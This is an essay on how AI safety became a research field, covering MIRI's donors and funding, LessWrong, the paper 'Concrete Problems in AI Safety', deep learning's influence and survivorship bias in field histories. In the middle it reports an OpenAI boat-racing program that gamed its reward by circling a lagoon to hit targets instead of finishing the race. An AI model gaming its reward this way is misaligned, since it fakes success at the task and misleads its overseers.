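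Krauss is probably right that most fields need a suitable method. His stronger claim, that methods are the main cause of new fields, is much harder to accept. He looks only at fields that formed, so he can't show how often a new method fails to produce one. Suppose 350 out of 1,000 new methods each produced a field. Every field would have a method behind it, but almost two thirds of the methods would not have produced a field.

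His definition also covers so much that a field without a method would be hard to find. Krauss's earlier article, *Redefining the scientific method*, reports that statistical methods alone play a part in 62 percent of all major discoveries. For fields named after their method, such as econometrics, the claim is close to true by definition. New methods have also become more common. *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann, 2026) used a machine-learning program to classify more than 3 million papers and estimated that the share mainly presenting a new method doubled from about 20 percent in 1980 to 40 percent in 2019. A new method is therefore more likely to appear near the start of a recent field by coincidence.

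Krauss had proposed his "new-methods-drive-science theory" in *Science of science* before this study. That doesn't make him wrong, but it would help if someone with no stake in the theory repeated his classification.

Explanations based on methods and on tractable problems can overlap, because a new method can make an old question tractable. Cancer researchers, for example, could not test the oncogene theory until biologists learned to read and copy DNA. In Krauss's view, the people who build the tool matter more than the people who state a problem well, because many others will see the question once the tool exists.

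The early efforts on AI give him mixed support. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work on goal stability relied on a theorem from 1955, and few people joined them. But inductive logic programming gave the Andersons a suitable method for machine ethics, and their field stayed small too.

### The Singularity Institute's donors and readers

The institute's early budgets seem to have been modest, judging by its fundraising. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the investor Peter Thiel led a drive in the winter of 2005–06 that matched donations up to $100,000. Five years later, Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000. In 2009 an intern discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, more than the limit of Thiel's match. The institute's income in those years was probably well below Snodin's threshold of about $2 million.

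Its community was more unusual. Yudkowsky wrote essays on clear thinking for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started in 2006. In February 2009 he set up LessWrong, where readers could write their own posts. The institute began a programme for visiting fellows the same year, and many fellows had first heard of it through LessWrong. In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing a long Harry Potter fan fiction about rational thinking. At least four major donors in 2013 had first heard of the institute through the story.

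The annual Singularity Summit, first held at Stanford University in May 2006, brought the institute together with scientists, technology entrepreneurs and journalists. Ideas also spread without any list of open problems. In December 2009 the third edition of the standard AI textbook mentioned Yudkowsky and Friendly AI for the first time, about two years before Muehlhauser posted his survey of open problems.

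This community, which Hibbard lacked, probably kept the institute going through its first decade. But readers and donors alone didn't create a research field. In 2012, after six years of summits and three years of LessWrong, Muehlhauser was still short of good researchers.

Much larger sums came later, many of them from effective altruists and people who had made money from cryptocurrency. Jed McCaleb, who created the Ripple currency, gave MIRI $500,000 worth of it in early 2014. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016, $3.75 million over three years in October 2017, about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. MIRI's 2017 fundraiser raised more than $2.5 million from over 300 donors, including $763,970 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

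MIRI's own research topics did not become a field during these years, which suggests that money alone is not enough to create one. Outsiders had little chance to join much of the work, because in 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of keeping its research private by default. MIRI received its largest grant in the same year that Soares admitted the main private project had largely failed.

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI despite doubts about its technical approach, which it expressed when it made its 2016 grant. In July 2017 Daniel Dewey, who had proposed value learning in 2011 and now worked for Open Philanthropy, published a critique of MIRI's work on agent design. He suggested that having machines learn from human behaviour might be more practical. The $3.75 million grant came three months later, and the timeline links it particularly to the success of logical induction. On that account, a good result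 helped to bring in the money.

### What changed between 2012 and 2017

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, improved rapidly in the same years. The table shows its progress alongside the money and the research.

| Year | Deep learning | Money for AI safety | Meetings and publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A neural network wins an image-recognition contest by a wide margin | The institute depends on individual donors | The institute holds its first workshop on logic and self-reference |
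| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | McCaleb gives MIRI $500,000 in cryptocurrency | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, and MIRI publishes its research agenda |
| 2015 | DeepMind describes one program that learns to play 49 Atari games | Elon Musk gives $10 million to the Future of Life Institute | AI researchers meet in Puerto Rico |
| 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol | Open Philanthropy makes its first grant to MIRI and gives about $5.6 million to a new centre at Berkeley | Researchers at Google and elsewhere publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
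| 2017 | Google researchers introduce the transformer, the design behind later language models | Open Philanthropy gives $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI | Christiano and colleagues train simulated robots from human comparisons |

Musk announced his gift 17 months before *Concrete Problems* appeared. The Future of Life Institute received nearly 300 applications for the money and chose 37 research teams in July 2015. Many researchers evidently had projects to propose before the best-known list of problems came out. The institute's survey of research questions may have helped them, but many probably would not have applied without the money.

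Deep learning affected what researchers could study, because the questions in *Concrete Problems* are easier to investigate with a program that learns. The paper asked how to stop a system from gaming its reward, causing damage as a side effect or exploring in dangerous ways. It also asked how people can supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money, and how the system can cope with situations unlike its training.

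At the end of 2016, for example, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit the same three targets repeatedly. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but the program scored about 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

The timing weakens the claim that someone needed to restate Yudkowsky's warning. Programs that could clearly show reward hacking in a varied environment appeared roughly a decade after he described it, and companies developed them for other reasons.

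But deep learning doesn't explain everything, because two research agendas from the summer of 2016 had very different histories. MIRI published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* on 27 July, about a month after *Concrete Problems*. Both discussed how to limit a system's side effects and how people could supervise work that they find hard to judge. Within a year MIRI scaled back its agenda because two of its main researchers had left and a third had taken leave. Researchers elsewhere continued to study some of the topics, but the programme itself depended on a handful of people.

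*Concrete Problems* came from researchers whose colleagues already studied machine learning, and they had the computers and reputation to interest others. This difference probably mattered more than the wording of the two agendas. It may also have protected AI safety from the kind of hostility that nanotechnology met. The institute, too, had sought a popular audience before it produced much technical work, and some leading researchers were scornful. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a co-inventor of inverse reinforcement learning, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Machine learning researchers found it harder to dismiss a paper by people from their own field.

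The field has grown since then. Stephen McAleese, a writer on AI safety, estimated that about 400 people worked on it full-time in 2022, 300 of them in technical research. In September 2025 he estimated about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy. These estimates depend on who is counted as working on safety, which is especially hard to decide inside AI companies, where the same person may make a model both safer and more useful.

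A near-tripling in three years is hard to attribute to a paper from 2016. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in 2023 the British government committed an initial £100 million to a task force that became its AI Safety Institute. The field no longer depends on one community's donors, and many of the new researchers joined because AI systems had become impressive, useful or alarming.

### Whether money produces the problems

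Tractable problems and money both help explain the growth of AI safety. Donors gave money because researchers finally had something sensible to spend it on, but donors also paid people to think until they came up with good problems.

The institute's donors paid for the workshops at which mathematicians refined the Löbian obstacle. *Concrete Problems* also had ties to the same small community. Dario Amodei, its lead author, had joined a 2011 phone call with Karnofsky and Tallinn about the institute's work, and his co-author Paul Christiano had attended one of the workshops. By March 2017 Open Philanthropy described both men as its technical advisers. They had other reasons to write the paper, and Google was already paying Amodei's salary. But the paper can't be treated as a cause independent of the earlier money and community.

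Logical induction seems to have worked in the other direction, since MIRI published the result before it received its larger grant. Results also came before funding in quantum computing. The institute's workshops followed a different order, so no general rule about which comes first fits all three cases.

Effective altruists make the question even harder to answer because they try to choose causes systematically. They commonly judge a cause by its importance, by how few people already work on it and by its tractability, meaning how much progress extra money would buy. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott argue in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that claims to technical expertise are central to how the movement justifies such choices. If funders look for tractable problems, well-funded fields will tend to have them even if only the money attracts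 researchers.

One way to isolate the effect of tractability would be to compare problems that had the same authors, publicity and potential funders. *Concrete Problems* presents five that nearly meet this condition. If researchers concentrated on the ones that were easiest to test and neglected the others, this would suggest that tractability had its own effect. Even then, companies' commercial interests would complicate the comparison, because a chatbot that games its reward is a bigger problem for its owner than a robot that takes too many risks when exploring.

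### Histories written by survivors

Most of the evidence comes from fields that succeeded. Snodin admitted that he and Kinniment struggled to find fields that had made some progress and then failed, or to get data on them. They probably knew of the two failed fields they used through effective altruists and futurists, who may favour technologies that are unusually ambitious and unpopular with mainstream scientists. There may be almost no record of more ordinary failures, such as a research topic that 30 people gave up after a few years.

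Studying only successful fields can make a common condition look like a cause. Suppose nine out of ten attempts to start a field begin with a tractable problem, and the problem makes no difference to their chances. Nine out of ten successful fields will then have begun with one. A historian who studied only those fields could easily conclude that tractable problems create fields. To test this, she would also need to know how many failed attempts began with one.

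The people who write the histories of research fields often took part in those fields. Daniel Callahan, who wrote one of the histories of bioethics that Muehlhauser used, was a founder of the Hastings Center. Muehlhauser had run MIRI before he went to work for one of its main funders, where he looked for lessons that the funder could apply to AI. He was unusually open about his doubts, and he included two fields that did badly. But an organisation that funds young fields has an interest in whether such funding works, and his first conclusion was that the usual methods, such as paying for conferences, fellowships and research centres, often work.

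AI safety has the same bias. Thousands of LessWrong posts and a detailed public chronicle record what the institute did, because it lasted and had devoted readers. Hibbard's emails survive partly because he argued with Yudkowsky on a public mailing list. Other people may have posed good technical problems about dangerous AI in the 2000s and found nobody to work on them. If so, their cases would be the best evidence that a tractable problem is not enough, but historians are least likely to find them.
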